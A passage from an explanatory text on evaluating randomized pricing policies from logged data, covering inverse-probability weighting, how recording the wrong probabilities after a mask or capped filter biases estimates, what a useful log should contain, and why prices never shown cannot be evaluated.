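Matching can mislead if people chose the logged decisions for a reason. If managers cut prices mainly on slow days, low prices will look worse than they are. Matching may also have favoured Chen and colleagues' system, which deliberately stays close to past decisions. This could partly explain why its lead over Rainbow shrank from eight percentage points on past data to 0.2 in the live test.

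If a program chooses prices at random and records the probabilities, it can correct for how often it used each price. To estimate the revenue per customer from always charging 11, it adds up the revenue from customers who paid 11, then divides by the probability of charging 11 and by the total number of customers.

In the five-price example, the floor is 10. The proposal policy chooses price 11 with probability 0.10. A mask raises this to 0.33, and a filter that allows five draws before falling back on 10 raises it to 0.28. For price 10, the corresponding probabilities are 0.15, 0.50 and 0.58.

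Suppose the shop uses the capped filter and true revenue per customer is 5.00 at a price of 10 and 5.50 at a price of 11. The table shows the average estimates with each set of probabilities.

| Recorded probabilities | Estimate for price 10 | Estimate for price 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Capped filter (correct) | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Mask | 5.84 | 4.58 |
| Proposal policy | 19.47 | 15.25 |

Both wrong records reverse the ranking of the two prices. The proposal policy's figures are so high that someone would probably notice the error. The mask's figures look plausible but overstate how well the fallback price performs, because they leave out the customers who got that price only after all five draws failed. More data would not correct either error.

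In this simple case, the shop could skip the calculation and average revenue among the customers who paid 11. That stops working once the policy gives different customers different probabilities, because those who paid 11 may not be typical.

A useful log therefore includes the final price, its probability after filtering, the floor and draw limit in effect at the time, and whether the program used the fallback. If Z is hard to calculate, the program can estimate it from extra draws, as in the ARAM tests.

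Even a perfect log covers only prices that the shop had some chance of charging. The shop can use the log to estimate how a higher floor of 11 would perform, because some customers saw 11 and 12. It cannot directly estimate the effect of lowering the floor to 9, because no customer saw that price and its recorded probability is zero. Rawat notes, in discussing video recommendations, that reweighting cannot recover outcomes that nobody observed.

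The shop can still draw limited conclusions if it assumes that at least as many customers would buy at 9 as at 10. Revenue of 5.00 per customer at a price of 10 means that half of the customers buy, so revenue at 9 would be between 4.50 and 9.00 per customer. Because this range includes 5.00, it does not show whether 9 is better than 10. To find out, the shop would have to charge 9 for a while, which requires a temporary exception to its floor.
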